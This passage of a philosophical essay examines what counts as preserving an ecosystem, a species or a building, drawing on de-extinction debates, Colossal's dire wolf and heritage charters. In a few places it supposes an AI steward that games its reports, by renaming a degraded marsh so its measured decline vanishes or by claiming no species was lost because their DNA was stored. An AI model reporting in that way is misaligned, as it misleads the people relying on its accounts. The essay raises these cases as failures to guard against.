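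A better answer to Sagoff is that the ecological facts rule out many choices, even if more than one remains. If reed cover normally varied between 60% and 80% from year to year, a collapse threshold of 70% would be absurd. The Gonakier trees died when the floods were low, regardless of what anyone thought about forests. Assessors can also report a range of plausible thresholds and the resulting categories, which is more honest than defending a single figure.

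Davis (2024), in *What Should Conservation Aim For?*, argues that the choice also depends on values. One theory holds that an ecosystem is healthy when its parts keep the whole going. Davis points out that we can apply this theory only if we already know which changes the whole can go through and remain the same ecosystem. In the uplands of mid-Wales, at least a thousand years of grazing have produced open moorland. Sheep stop trees from growing, which helps the heather, and the moor feeds the sheep. On that description, the sheep maintain the ecosystem. But if the ecosystem is really a forest in poor condition, the sheep prevent its recovery. The charity Rewilding Britain wanted to remove most of them, while many local people valued the moor as a working landscape and the sheep farms as places where people speak Welsh. Davis thinks only a value judgement can decide between the two descriptions.

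He finds that even judgments of ecological damage that almost everyone shares depend on values. Almost everyone agrees that nutrient pollution from sewage and chicken farms has damaged the River Wye, because almost everyone wants fish and clean water. Yet when nutrients build up naturally, they help turn lakes into bogs that people now value as habitat.

Norway's coastal heathland was forest until people cleared it. They kept the land open for several thousand years by grazing it and burning the heather. As they gave up these practices, mostly since 1950, trees began to take over, so a steward that left the heath alone would lose it. Norwegian assessors now list the heathland as Endangered, which means they count the return of trees to grazed land as a loss, while rewilders in Wales would call it a recovery.

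Davis is right that values help decide which ecosystem to keep, but it is less clear that they decide when an ecosystem has ended. Both sides in Wales could agree that the moor will be gone once trees cover it. They disagree about whether to protect a moor or a Welsh upland, which could be a moor at one time and a forest at another. A defining feature also doesn't have to be valuable. Flooding explains why the Gonakier forests grow where they do, and even someone who wanted to cut them down could identify them by it. Once people have chosen how to describe what they are protecting, whether it still exists is mostly a question of fact, though there may be some room for dispute over the threshold. Davis would have the people concerned settle questions of value by deliberating together.

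### When the old conditions cannot return

Assessors usually take their initial values from a reference state, the past or modelled condition against which conservationists judge a site. The Red List standard uses a rough starting date of 1750, just before industry began to transform ecosystems on a large scale. A changing climate can make that state impossible to restore. For example, models of the upland swamps on the sandstone of south-eastern Australia project that their range will shrink by 58% to 90% over 50 years. Where the climate no longer suits a swamp, assessors can still use the reference state to measure what has been lost, but it is a poor target for the steward.

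Scientists at the US National Park Service and its partner organisations developed a framework for such cases called "resist, accept, direct". Managers can resist a change by trying to maintain or restore the old conditions, accept it and let the ecosystem develop by itself, or direct it towards a new condition they prefer. If rising seas threaten a salt marsh, managers might resist by adding mud to raise the ground, or accept the change and let the marsh become a mudflat. They could direct the change by clearing farmland behind the marsh so that it can move inland, or by bringing in plants that tolerate deeper water.

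A steward that strictly follows the order "protect this salt marsh" can only resist change. Resisting might cost more and more, and the steward could end up building the wall and sluice gates. The steward that restocked the marsh with hardier species was directing the change, although nobody had told it to. The framework sets out the options but gives no rule for choosing among them. A manager can also combine them, for instance by resisting for twenty years while a new marsh forms inland.

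Ecologists disagree about how to treat the ecosystems that result. In 2006 Richard Hobbs and colleagues drew attention to "novel ecosystems", new combinations of species that human activity creates but that persist without human upkeep. Supporters argue that restoring some of these places is no longer practical, and that managers should consider what lives there now. Critics such as Carolina Murcia and colleagues replied in 2014 that nobody has a reliable test for when an ecosystem can no longer be restored, and that the label gives governments and companies an excuse to give up on restoration.

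Keith and colleagues partly support both sides. They report that ecosystems rarely recover from collapse in practice. Sometimes this is because a species no longer exists, as seems true of the Aral salmon, and then the old ecosystem cannot come back. But they also list high costs and continuing threats as other reasons. In those cases, "cannot be restored" may only mean that nobody is willing to pay for the work or remove the threat.

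They also warn assessors not to treat a damaged natural ecosystem as a separate, partly human-made type, because this makes the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a steward renames the reed marsh "mixed brackish wetland" when reed cover has fallen to 35%. That figure becomes the new initial value, and the severity drops from 75% to zero even though no reeds have grown back. A novel ecosystem can have its own entry on the Red List, but only if it has replaced one that has fully collapsed. Until then, the steward should keep reporting the site as a reed marsh that is three quarters of the way to collapse.

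## Descent: what would make an animal a member of a lost species?

The Aral salmon seems to be extinct, so it would still be missing even if the rivers refilled the Aral Sea. Suppose a steward offers to make new ones. It would take cells from a living relative, edit their DNA to match a museum specimen's, and raise the resulting fish. Whether those fish would be Aral salmon depends on what makes an animal a member of that species.

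Biologists define species in many ways. Lynch, in *Colossal Disinformation* (2026), puts the number of definitions at up to 27, but most of them rely on one of four things:

- interbreeding: a species is a group of organisms that breed with one another and not with outsiders;
- ancestry: a species is a branch of the tree of life, with its own beginning and history;
- form: organisms belong to one species if their bodies or genes are similar enough;
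- ecological role: organisms belong to one species if they occupy the same niche.

In nature these criteria usually pick out the same groups, because animals that share recent ancestors also tend to look alike, live in similar ways and breed with one another. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh gives an exception in Hiller, Odenbaugh and colleagues' *Philosophers On The Science & Ethics of Resurrecting Extinct Species*, a collection of short essays. Several species of leopard frog have the same form and differ only in traits such as their calls and mating behaviour. The laboratory salmon would be a more awkward exception. It might look like the old fish, eat the same food and even be able to breed with them, although neither its parents nor its grandparents came from Aral salmon.

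### Species as individuals

Since the 1970s, many philosophers of biology have followed David Hull and Michael Ghiselin in treating a species as an individual, a single thing spread out over time and space. On this view, a species has a beginning, an end and a location, and its organisms are parts of it, much as cells are parts of a body. The usual contrast is with gold, which is anything with atomic number 79, wherever and whenever it forms. If all the gold in the universe vanished and new atoms with that number formed later, there would be gold again.

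Hull drew the consequence for extinct animals. He imagined a species of wild turkey giving rise to birds genetically identical to the dodo, and said that these would be a second species, because they would not descend from dodos. Odenbaugh, in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* (2023), sets out the argument that many people have built on this view:

1. A species can evolve only if its organisms inherit traits.
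2. Organisms inherit traits only if each generation is causally connected to the one before.
3. So a species is a historical entity, a thing whose parts are causally connected through time.
4. De-extinction would require one species to have members at two times with no causal connection between them.
5. So de-extinction is impossible.

Hobbes's friend White had similarly claimed that nothing at all can go out of existence and come back. Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction* (2018), reply that someone can take a watch apart for repair and put it together again, so being an individual does not obviously rule out a gap in existence. They also borrow a point from Judith Crane. Cars can run on petrol, but it doesn't follow that every car has petrol in it. Similarly, even if evolution requires unbroken reproduction while it is going on, it doesn't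 follow that a species must reproduce without a break for as long as it exists.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher questioned whether descent always matters so much. He described a species of whiptail lizard that naturalists believed had arisen when two other species hybridised. If it died out and the same two species later hybridised again, the new lizards might be indistinguishable from the old ones. Kitcher saw no biological purpose in counting the old and new lizards as two species, though Hull would have had to. Kitcher's answer seems better for a biologist studying how the lizards live, but a steward of the original population would have a reason to record that it had died out.

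### Copying and descent

The more direct reply is that step 4 is false, because the laboratory supplies the causal connection. Odenbaugh compares a baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, whom nobody doubts is human even though ordinary reproduction did not take place. Slater and Clatterbuck add cases in which reproduction involves long delays or help from another species. Desert plants lie dormant for years between rains. One parasitic worm grows inside a grasshopper, then makes it jump into water, where the worm can lay its eggs. If such delays and helpers don't break a lineage, the critic has to explain why a laboratory would.

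Campbell (2017) goes further in *On the Authenticity of De-Extinct Organisms, and the Genesis Argument*, describing de-extinction as "highly delayed, human-assisted reproduction". His example is the huia, a New Zealand songbird that collectors helped hunt to extinction. Scientists would read huia DNA from museum specimens and compare it with DNA from the kokako, a close living relative. They would take a living kokako cell and replace every gene that differed with a synthetic huia version. They would multiply the edited cells, turn them into the kind that develop into eggs and sperm, and inject them into chicken embryos. When the chickens grew up and mated, some of their eggs would hatch into birds with the genes and appearance of huia.

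Campbell asks whether such a bird would have the evolutionary past that people value in wild animals. His answer rests on what he calls the copying principle: an accurate copy has the same design as the original, and that design is still the work of whoever or whatever first produced it. A house that builders copy from another still has the first architect's design. In the same way, a huia hen passes to her chick a body that natural selection shaped over millions of years in New Zealand's forests. If scientists later copy the chick's genes and traits accurately, the new bird has that ancient design too.

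This also separates species from the dunes and paintings that Elliot wrote about. Campbell imagines hoping that his grandchildren will see a canyon he admires. If miners destroy it and engineers carve a perfect substitute, his hope fails. But a hope that they will hear a kokako sing can come true long after the bird he heard is dead, because kokako last only by producing others like themselves.

The copying principle is persuasive about design, but it does not settle whether the new bird belongs to the species. The second house has the same architect and is still a different house. Campbell therefore needs his further claim that the new bird descends from the huia whose genes the scientists copied. In vitro fertilisation gives this claim only limited support, because an IVF embryo comes from a living egg and a living sperm of its parents' own species, while the new huia comes from a kokako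 cell. Its edited gene sequences trace back to a huia museum specimen, but its cells descend from kokako and, before them, the common ancestor of both birds, without ever passing through a huia.

So the dispute is over whether descent runs through cells or through copied information. Viruses support Campbell's side, because a virus multiplies by getting a host cell to build new viruses, and biologists treat these as its offspring even though they need not contain any of its material. In animals, however, cells and information have always been passed on together, so the ordinary meanings of "parent" and "offspring" don't clearly settle a case in which the two are separated.

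Accuracy is another difficulty. When geneticists tried to reconstruct the genome of the extinct Christmas Island rat, they could not recover nearly 5% of it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why de-extinction is impossible but could work anyway* (2022). Many of the missing genes affected immunity and smell. Scientists would have to fill such gaps with a living relative's DNA, and some critics would call the result a hybrid. Odenbaugh replies that hybrids also occur in nature. Brown bears on three Alaskan islands are still brown bears even though they carry polar bear mitochondria, the small structures that supply a cell's energy. An animal can therefore carry a little foreign DNA and still belong to its species, but how much is too much remains an open question. In the extreme case, where engineers merely took inspiration from mammoths to design a cold-tolerant elephant, Slater and Clatterbuck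 agree that the animal would lack the right connection to mammoths to count as a mammoth.

Katz, who regards restored forests as artefacts, objected in 2022 that revived animals are artefacts too. In Odenbaugh's summary, Katz holds that only humans design things, and that designing even part of an animal makes it an artefact without the integrity of a natural animal. Odenbaugh replies that natural selection also designs, without a designer. Campbell's example strengthens the reply, because his scientists would build the huia without designing it, and would hardly know how to design one. Katz's test for an artefact also requires that people give the thing a new function, but a huia that went back to digging grubs out of rotten logs would have its old function.

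### Four descriptions of the result

Suppose the huia project works, and a flock of the new birds is breeding in the forest. *The Extinction and De-Extinction of Species* (Siipi and Finkelman, 2017) distinguishes four ways to describe what has happened.

- Replication: the birds are copies that do not belong to the huia species, which is still extinct. This fits the view that extinction is final, and some definitions by interbreeding or ecological role.
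- Re-creation: the birds are huia, but the species is still extinct. Siipi and Finkelman find no definition of species that allows this.
- Non-extinction: the birds are huia, and the species never went extinct. This may fit definitions by form or ancestry.
- Literal resurrection: the species went extinct, and now it exists again. This fits definitions by form, but only if extinction need not be final.

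Slater and Clatterbuck dispute part of this scheme. Siipi and Finkelman read the interbreeding definition as requiring that members can actually breed with one another, which excludes animals separated by extinction. Slater and Clatterbuck object that, on such a strict reading, two hens would not belong to the same species either.

Odenbaugh suggests that if scientists manage to bring back a species, we should conclude that it never went extinct. Ornithologists concluded the same about the black-browed babbler when it turned up in Borneo in 2020, after 170 years without a sighting. Campbell regards the choice to call this "non-extinction" as a minor linguistic matter, but it could matter more for a steward. A steward that was supposed to prevent extinctions, and had stored the DNA sequences of every species in its care, might report that it had never lost one, even if the forest were empty.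 Requiring it to report a species as lost once no living member remains would prevent this, whatever philosophers decide about a later return.

### The dire wolf

On 7 April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a biotechnology company in Texas, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that disappeared from the Americas more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had read DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone. They made 20 edits in 14 genes of grey wolf cells, cloned the cells, and used domestic dogs as surrogate mothers. The dogs gave birth to three white pups, Romulus, Remus and Khaleesi.

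Only 15 of the edits introduced dire wolf variants, according to the company press release that Lynch quotes. The variants that would have given dire wolves a pale coat can cause deafness and blindness in grey wolves, so the scientists whitened the pups by switching off two other genes, which they knew to be safe. The coat resembles what they believe a dire wolf's looked like, but they did not copy it from one. In that respect the pups are like the elephant that engineers model on a mammoth.

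Colossal defends the name in a Q&A, *Is Colossal's Dire Wolf Really a Dire Wolf?* The company points out that biologists have no single definition of species, and says the edits gave its animals the features that set dire wolves apart, such as their size, broad skull and heavy build. It calls the process "functional de-extinction", which means producing an animal that resembles an extinct species, is genetically similar to it and can thrive today. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief science officer, told a reporter that it was defining species by form: "if they look like this animal, then they are the animal".

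Colossal also says that grey wolves and dire wolves share 99.5% of their DNA and that it has restored precisely the 0.5% that differs. That cannot be right, because it made only 20 edits. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* quotes a palaeogeneticist who puts the difference at 12,235,000 places in the genome, or about 600,000 for every edit. Most of the differences may have little effect on the body, and a few well-chosen edits could still produce a close likeness, but not a dire wolf.

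Shapiro seemed to accept this a few weeks later. "Our animals are grey wolves with 20 edits that are cloned," she told *New Scientist*, adding that the company had said so from the beginning. When *Live Science* asked the company for comment, a spokesperson repeated that it had brought back the dire wolf. The two statements are compatible only if "grey wolf" describes the animals' descent and "dire wolf" their appearance, and most people would not have understood the announcement that way.

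The pups may not even resemble dire wolves. In *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), the IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the IUCN's experts on wild dogs, refused to call them dire wolves or ecological proxies, which are living organisms that fill the role of an extinct one. The group saw no evidence that the pups differed in form from grey wolves or resembled dire wolves, whose behaviour and ecology nobody can observe. It added that the dire wolf's environment is gone, including prey such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, and that grey wolves now occupy its niche.

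Colossal and the specialist group both appeal to the IUCN's 2016 guiding principles on proxies for extinct species. Colossal is right that the principles do not call for a faithful replica, but they do call for a "functional equivalent able to restore ecological functions or processes". The pups are not restoring anything in the 2,000-acre preserve where they live. People feed them, and Shapiro herself has said that they could not survive in the wild.

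In *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages* (*Biology Letters*, November 2026), Davinack and Daniels trace the confusion to lineage–genome conflation, their term for treating a reconstructed set of genes as if it were the line of descent it came from. They regard a species as a population with a continuous history. The last survivor of a species still belongs to it because of its ancestry, and so does an animal that people move to a new habitat. The pups do not belong to the dire wolf species because they descend from grey wolves, whose lineage separated from that of dire wolves about 5.7 million years ago. One animal's genome also could not restore the variety that a whole population once had, including its local differences and its record of past migrations and declines.

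They conclude that anyone who promises to restore a species should say what is to be restored, because different aims require different evidence. The table applies their five aims to the pups.

| Aim | What would count as success | Colossal's wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The animals descend from the extinct population | They descend from grey wolves |
| Genetic diversity | The old population's variants and structure return | 15 of the edits introduced dire wolf variants |
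| Form | Body, physiology and behaviour match | The company reports a match in build and coat, which the IUCN's specialists dispute |
| Ecological function | The animals do comparable work in a present-day ecosystem | They live in captivity |
| Historical community | The original prey, competitors and conditions return | Much of the prey is extinct |

The abstract states flatly that de-extinction cannot recover extinct species, but the paper's argument is narrower. Davinack and Daniels apply it mainly to editing living relatives, and they treat animals grown from preserved cells or embryos as harder cases. They also accept that an engineered population could count as a replacement under a strongly ecological definition of species. Against Campbell, they hold that even a complete synthetic genome would produce a new population, assembled from stored information. The paper offers little to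 persuade someone who thinks information is enough for descent. But Campbell's argument requires a high-fidelity copy of the extinct animal, and the dire wolf pups are plainly not that, so the two sides can agree on this case.

### Whether the species has to be the same

Whether the new animals belong to the lost species may not matter as long as they are worth having. In *Why wake the dead?*, Lean (2020) rejects three reasons for insisting that they belong to it. The first is that de-extinction would otherwise not deserve its name. Lean replies that de-extinction techniques are grouped together because they use the remains of extinct populations, whatever scientists make from them. The second is that the animals would be inauthentic and therefore worthless. He answers that people and cultures differ in how much they value authenticity, and that many would welcome something new just as much.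 The third is that people have a duty to extinct species that only resurrection could fulfill. Lean denies that this duty exists and thinks that acting on it would leave the world with fewer species.

Identity would matter most for the supposed debt. If Americans owe something to the passenger pigeon, which hunters wiped out, they can hardly repay that debt with a different pigeon. Without the debt, Lean's position is reasonable for anyone deciding whether to fund a project. But a steward told to protect passenger pigeons would have failed at its task if it filled the forest with edited relatives, even if doing so did some good.

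Corinne Persinger and Clare Palmer welcome the shift away from identity for another reason. Writing in the collection by Hiller and colleagues, they agree that Colossal's pups are not dire wolves and doubt that the pups have any useful role. But they think conservationists have cared too much about genetic purity, or freedom from other species' genes. As the climate changes, it may make more sense to ask whether animals can thrive and be useful in their ecosystems. On this view, a merely "thylacine-ish" animal could be good enough to replace the thylacine, the marsupial predator also known as the Tasmanian tiger.

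Function alone is an odd way to define a species, though. In Siberia, the scientist Sergey Zimov and his colleagues are trying to recreate the grassland where mammoths once lived. They have brought in horses, reindeer, musk oxen and yaks, but none can knock down trees as mammoths did, so the team uses a tank, which nobody would call a mammoth even though it does one of the mammoth's jobs. Even if only living things could count as replacements, a steward that looked only at function could replace a rare grazing animal with a common one that kept the grass equally short.

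### Red wolves and coyotes

The red wolf is Persinger and Palmer's best example of how trying to keep a species genetically pure can do harm. Its only wild population lives in North Carolina, where red wolves sometimes mate with coyotes. The US government's 2023 recovery plan gives priority to sterilising 10% of the local coyotes and killing 5%, at an estimated cost of almost $6 million. Biologists test litters for a coyote parent, and a 2013 management plan recommended killing hybrid pups. There have been at least four hybrid litters since 2021, a real loss for a population struggling to establish itself. Yet the red wolves these measures protect already seem to carry some coyote genes from earlier interbreeding.

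Some wild canines on the Gulf Coast of the United States, known as "ghost wolves", have about 60% red wolf ancestry. They descend from hybrids that lived more than 50 years ago, before biologists took the last red wolves into captivity in the 1970s. They carry genetic variants from the old red wolf population that the captive animals lack, and some researchers want to give them a larger role in the species' recovery. A steward that accepted only pure red wolves would exclude these canines and so lose some of what remained of the species.

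Purity and descent are therefore different standards. The ghost wolves are impure but descend from red wolves, whereas Colossal's pups have no dire wolf in their pedigree. A steward that cared about lineage would have more reason to protect a ghost wolf than to make another dire wolf. Colossal has also cloned four ghost wolves and says that a definition of species may include hybrids. But it plans to edit out their coyote genes, which, as Persinger and Palmer point out, suggests that it still wants them as pure as possible.

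Descent alone is too loose a test, however. If red wolves and their descendants mated only with coyotes, red wolf ancestry would fall to 50% in the first generation, 25% in the second, and about 3% by the fifth. Every descendant would have a red wolf ancestor, but the red wolf would no longer exist as a distinct population. Persinger and Palmer accept that interbreeding can end a rare species in this way. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox whose last known member died in Poland in 1627, but the aurochs is still considered extinct.

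So the coyote programme has a sound purpose, even if killing pups is a harsh way to pursue it. A less harsh rule might count animals as red wolves if they descend from the old population and live in a group that breeds mostly within itself. This rule would admit some hybrids, and could allow biologists to bring ghost wolves into the breeding programme without letting the species merge with coyotes. Setting the limit would still require judgement, as it did for reed cover in a marsh.

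### If extinction seems reversible

A standard that is too loose can also do harm before any species is lost. If people believe that scientists can bring animals back, they may see less need to protect the ones that remain, an example of what economists call moral hazard. Slater and Clatterbuck, who think that de-extinction is possible in principle, take the worry seriously. Laws to protect endangered species would lose much of their justification if extinction were only temporary. Those laws also protect the habitat of many less popular species, which nobody would pay to revive.

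Within two days of Colossal's announcement, US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department helps enforce the Endangered Species Act, told people to "pick your favourite species and call up Colossal". *Some companies claim they can 'resurrect' species* (Pam, 2026) reproduces the remark from a news article. In a post on X, which Lynch quotes, Burgum wrote that it was "time to fundamentally change how we think about species conservation". He hoped for a future "where populations are never at risk" and complained that 97% of the species on the endangered list stay there. Lynch replies that they stay because people have failed to protect their habitats. That is at least part of the reason, and an edited animal would also need a habitat.

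Burgum has used de-extinction as an argument for changing the law, but his words do not show that any species has lost protection because of that argument, and an official who already disliked the Act might have found a different one. Phelan (2026), in *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*, reports that the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which is part of Burgum's department, has since formed a partnership with Colossal to store DNA from endangered species. The Act protects about 2,300 species, and its funding has not kept up with the growing list. Stored DNA could help protect wild populations, or it could become an excuse for doing less to protect them.

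Evidence about the public is more reassuring. In *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard* (2026), Lean, Latham and colleagues studied whether the prospect of de-extinction makes people less committed to conservation. In an article about the results, Lean and Latham conclude that it is unjustified to claim that de-extinction necessarily creates this moral hazard. They still think advocates of de-extinction have a duty to be clear about what they can and cannot do, and they praise a European project that calls its cattle "aurochs 2.0" and describes them as proxies for the aurochs.

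The IUCN's approach has a similar safeguard. Its guiding principles call the term "de-extinction" misleading and treat the animals as proxies, and the Canid Specialist Group says that making proxies for the dire wolf does not change that species' conservation status. The group also warns that the pups could endanger the status of living species, such as the grey wolf in the United States. Under this approach, the Aral salmon would stay listed as extinct even if a steward released a thousand edited salmon into the Aral Sea.

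## Material, design and craft: how heritage rules treat rebuilding

Buildings don't reproduce, so a steward protecting a cathedral can't use descent to judge whether it has been preserved. A cathedral lasts because people repair it. Masons replace decayed stone, and after a few centuries much of the fabric, as conservators call a building's physical material, may be far younger than the building. Architects and conservators have argued since the nineteenth century about how much replacement a building can undergo and still count as preserved. They have had to write rules and apply them to real buildings, unlike the philosophers who discuss the Ship of Theseus.

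### Restoring a building or leaving it alone

Western Europeans became interested in preserving medieval buildings around the end of the eighteenth century. They often "restored" them by completing what the builders had left unfinished and removing later additions. Eugène Viollet-le-Duc, the French architect who restored Notre-Dame in Paris and the walls of Carcassonne, wrote that to restore a building is to "re-establish it in a complete state that may never have existed". The English critic John Ruskin helped lead the opposition. "We have no right whatever to touch them," he wrote of old buildings. "They are not ours." He thought they belonged partly to the people who built them and partly to all future generations.

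Viollet-le-Duc saw a cathedral as above all a design, which a later architect could complete, while Ruskin saw it as the particular stones, as earlier people had left them. Neither view is a good rule by itself for an AI steward. Viollet-le-Duc's view would let the AI demolish a fine eighteenth-century chapel to make room for a medieval tower that nobody ever built. Ruskin's view, taken literally, would forbid it to mend a leaking roof, though Ruskin was arguing against restoration, not repair.

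The anthropologist Christoph Brumann quotes both men in *How to Be Authentic in the UNESCO World Heritage System* and finds that the profession is still divided. Curators tend to want the original material, while architects and town planners often care more about how the whole looks.

### What the Venice Charter rules out

The written rules mostly follow Ruskin's view. In 1964, a congress of architects and conservators in Venice approved the *International Charter for the Conservation and Restoration of Monuments and Sites*, usually known as the Venice Charter. The International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS), the main professional body in the field, later adopted it.

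Article 9 of the Venice Charter requires restorers to respect original material and authentic documents, and to stop "at the point where conjecture begins". Any unavoidable addition beyond that point must look like work of the restorers' own time. Under Article 12, replacements for missing parts must fit in with the whole but remain distinguishable from the original, so that nobody mistakes them for historical evidence. Article 11 protects the work of every period. A restorer may remove a later layer only in exceptional cases, and the person in charge of the work may not make that decision alone.

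These articles treat a building as a historical document. If a restorer guesses at a missing carving and hides the join, later historians may mistake the new carving for a medieval one. New stone is much less of a problem if they can tell it is new.

The drafters were stricter about excavated ruins. Article 15 rules out all reconstruction "a priori" and permits only anastylosis, the reassembly of existing fallen pieces. The article comes under the heading "Excavations", so it is not a general ban on rebuilding. Cameron (2008) points out in *From Warsaw to Mostar* that the charter does not address rebuilding large parts of a city. For a church that is still standing, the main restriction is the charter's limit on conjecture.

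The limit on conjecture depends on how much people know, but the rule for ruins does not. A steward that found better drawings of a damaged church would be free to restore more of it. A steward could have a complete and accurate plan of an excavated temple and still not be allowed to rebuild it.

No one should rely too heavily on a charter's exact wording, though. Houbart and Dawans (2015), who studied the archives, note that charters are written by people, "sometimes very tired, in a hurry, and even arguing with each other".

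### Why the Nara meeting widened the test

The charter's ideas soon gained official force through the World Heritage List, which UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, runs under a 1972 treaty. Governments nominate sites, ICOMOS assesses the cultural ones, and a committee of 21 countries decides which to list. From the late 1970s, a cultural site had to pass a test of authenticity in design, materials, workmanship and setting.

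In 1993 Japan nominated the Hōryūji for World Heritage listing. This temple complex near Nara has buildings from the seventh and eighth centuries that may be the oldest wooden ones in the world. Carpenters had restored them extensively in the thirteenth, seventeenth and twentieth centuries, taking buildings partly or wholly apart, replacing damaged timber and putting the buildings back together. Some European experts doubted that the result was authentic, so Japan invited specialists to Nara in November 1994 to reconsider the idea of authenticity.

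*The Nara document on authenticity* (ICOMOS, 1994) says that people conserve heritage because of the values they attribute to it, and that understanding those values requires credible sources of information. Under paragraph 13, these sources may cover a building's design, materials, use, traditional techniques, location, and "spirit and feeling". The list is open-ended, and a site does not have to do well on every item.

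Paragraph 11 rejects fixed criteria on the grounds that judgements about a site's value, and about which sources are credible, can differ between cultures and even within one culture. A single checklist would then impose one culture's judgement on everyone else, so experts should judge each site within the culture it belongs to.

The Canadian conservator Herb Stovel, who drafted the Nara document with the Belgian Raymond Lemaire, explains authenticity more clearly than the document does. In *Origins and influence of the Nara document on authenticity*, Stovel (2008) explains that experts first have to say why a site matters and then ask whether the features that carry that value are genuine. Authenticity is not a value in its own right, and a site can have more of it in some respects than in others. For example, replacing a worn doorstep with an identical new one would do little harm to a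 house that people value for its floor plan, but a lot of harm if they value the hollow that three centuries of feet have worn in the stone.

Some of these ideas predate Nara. In 1979 the French inspector of monuments Michel Parent told the World Heritage Committee that authenticity depends on the nature of the property. He considered a wooden temple in Kyoto undeniably authentic, although its keepers had been replacing decayed timbers for ten centuries. He added that only some of the glass in western Europe's medieval windows is original, and that people don't value the windows any less for it.

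### Ise and the rest of Japan

Ise, Japan's most important Shinto shrine, is the usual example of a building that survives the replacement of its material. About every twenty years, carpenters build new halls on the empty one of two neighbouring plots. Priests move the kami, the deities who live there, into the new halls, and workers take down the old halls. According to Japan House London's *Shikinen Sengū and the Okihiki Festival* (2026), this rebuilding has gone on for more than 1,300 years. Craftspeople also renew over 1,500 sacred treasures and garments each time. The 63rd cycle began in 2025 and will end in 2033.

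Much of the work is public. Over 15 days in May and June 2026, 57,900 people pulled timber through the streets to the outer shrine, according to *第１次「陸曳」５万7900人参加 最終日も威勢良く 伊勢神宮式年遷宮* (2026) in the local newspaper 伊勢新聞 (Ise Shimbun). About 37,900 of them belonged to 53 local teams, and the rest came from all over the country. On the last day, people from one neighbourhood sang as they hauled a five-metre cypress log for the doors of the main hall.

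Ise is a more extreme case than the Ship of Theseus. The Athenians replaced one plank at a time, so they never had two ships, but at Ise the new halls are finished before the kami leave the old ones. By Locke's reasoning, the new hall is a second building and a replica of the first. Ise has therefore lasted for thirteen centuries as a place of worship, a design and the skill to carry it out, rather than as a building.

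An AI steward told to "protect the Ise shrine" could easily make the mistake of treating the present halls with preservatives, putting them under a glass roof and cancelling the next rebuilding to save the wood. Because the shrine is rebuilt every twenty years, a carpenter who works on one rebuilding at 25 can lead the next at 45. If the steward cancelled two in a row, the gap would be sixty years, and hardly anyone who had done the work would be left to teach it.

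Applying the Ise rule to the rest of Japan would be just as bad a mistake. Stovel reports that the Nara meeting was held partly because Japanese conservators felt misunderstood. They complained above all about Western books that described the Japanese as rebuilding their temples every twenty years. Such rebuilding is very rare. Stovel says that only Ise does it in modern times, while Brumann puts the number at fewer than a dozen Shinto shrines.

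The ordinary practice is to take a wooden building apart from time to time, replace what has rotted and reassemble it. At the Hōryūji, carpenters replace as little as they can, and the joints are so exact that a new piece fits only if it matches the old one. Brumann concludes that this differs from the Venice Charter's ideal only in degree. Luxen (2019), in *The Nara document*, describes the shrines and temples of Nikko, which he inspected for ICOMOS in 1998. Their keepers have recorded every repair and the reasons for it since the seventeenth century. They replace decayed wood with identical parts of the same species and use pigments from the same places. In Luxen's view, they were following the Venice Charter's principles centuries before it existed.

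A Japanese participant told Brumann that the Europeans and Americans at Nara seemed almost disappointed to learn that Japanese conservation was not so different from their own. An AI steward that had learnt about Japan from the books Stovel mentions might scrap an eighth-century hall because it thought it was respecting local custom.

### Warsaw, Bagrati and Notre-Dame

The World Heritage Committee faced its first hard case almost at once, when Poland nominated Warsaw's historic centre in 1978. The Nazis had destroyed about 85% of the centre, and the Poles had rebuilt it after the war. ICOMOS first asked for more study, then recommended listing it because the documentation was excellent and the centre had become a national symbol. The committee's executive group was divided and postponed the decision. Parent thought that an entirely rebuilt town should not, at first sight, be on the list,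 but he asked whether it might qualify on grounds "not of Art but of History".

In 1980 the committee listed Warsaw as a symbol of an exceptionally successful reconstruction, connected with events of great historical importance. The history of the rebuilding decided the case, and ICOMOS tied the site's authenticity to the work done between 1945 and 1966. The post-war brickwork is therefore the original material of the listed site. If a steward found better drawings of the pre-war houses and rebuilt the centre more accurately, it would be destroying what the committee had listed.

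The executive group insisted that Warsaw was not a precedent, and the committee tightened its guidelines to accept reconstruction only if it rested on complete documentation "and to no extent on conjecture". Cameron remarks that this standard is technically impossible to meet. In 2005 the committee made another exception when it listed the old bridge area of Mostar in Bosnia, where an international team had rebuilt a bridge that shelling destroyed in 1993. The committee listed the area only for its symbolic value and gave the new buildings no credit as architecture.

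By contrast, the committee opposed the rebuilding of Bagrati Cathedral in Kutaisi, Georgia. The cathedral dates from the eleventh century and was half in ruins when the committee listed it in 1994 with the nearby Gelati Monastery. After Georgia announced plans to rebuild it, the committee put the site on its danger list in 2010 and urged the government to "halt immediately all interventions" (quoted in Applis, 2020). Georgia finished the work in 2012 anyway.

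The committee then found that the changes had "irreversibly compromised" the cathedral's authenticity. The builders had ignored ICOMOS's advice to reuse the remaining original blocks, and had set reinforced concrete into the old walls in a way that nobody could undo. The committee therefore judged the cathedral by its material and by the permanence of the damage. In July 2017 the committee listed Gelati separately, as Agenda.ge's *Medieval Gelati Monastery returns to World Heritage List* (2017) reported, and Bagrati lost its place. Brumann notes that the rebuilding made Bagrati more attractive to pilgrims, so someone who judged it by its religious use might have concluded that it had become more authentic and should stay on the list.

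How to rebuild Notre-Dame was a national decision, not a vote on the heritage list. The fire of 15 April 2019 destroyed the medieval roof frame and the spire that Viollet-le-Duc had added. Architects proposed new materials and contemporary designs, but after intense debate the French chose to rebuild what had been there, in wood and lead. Philippe Villeneuve, the chief architect, explained the decision in a lecture printed in JCIC-Heritage's *Restoration of Notre-Dame de Paris and Philosophy of Monuments Conservation*, the report of a Japanese symposium held in November 2024, a week before the cathedral reopened.

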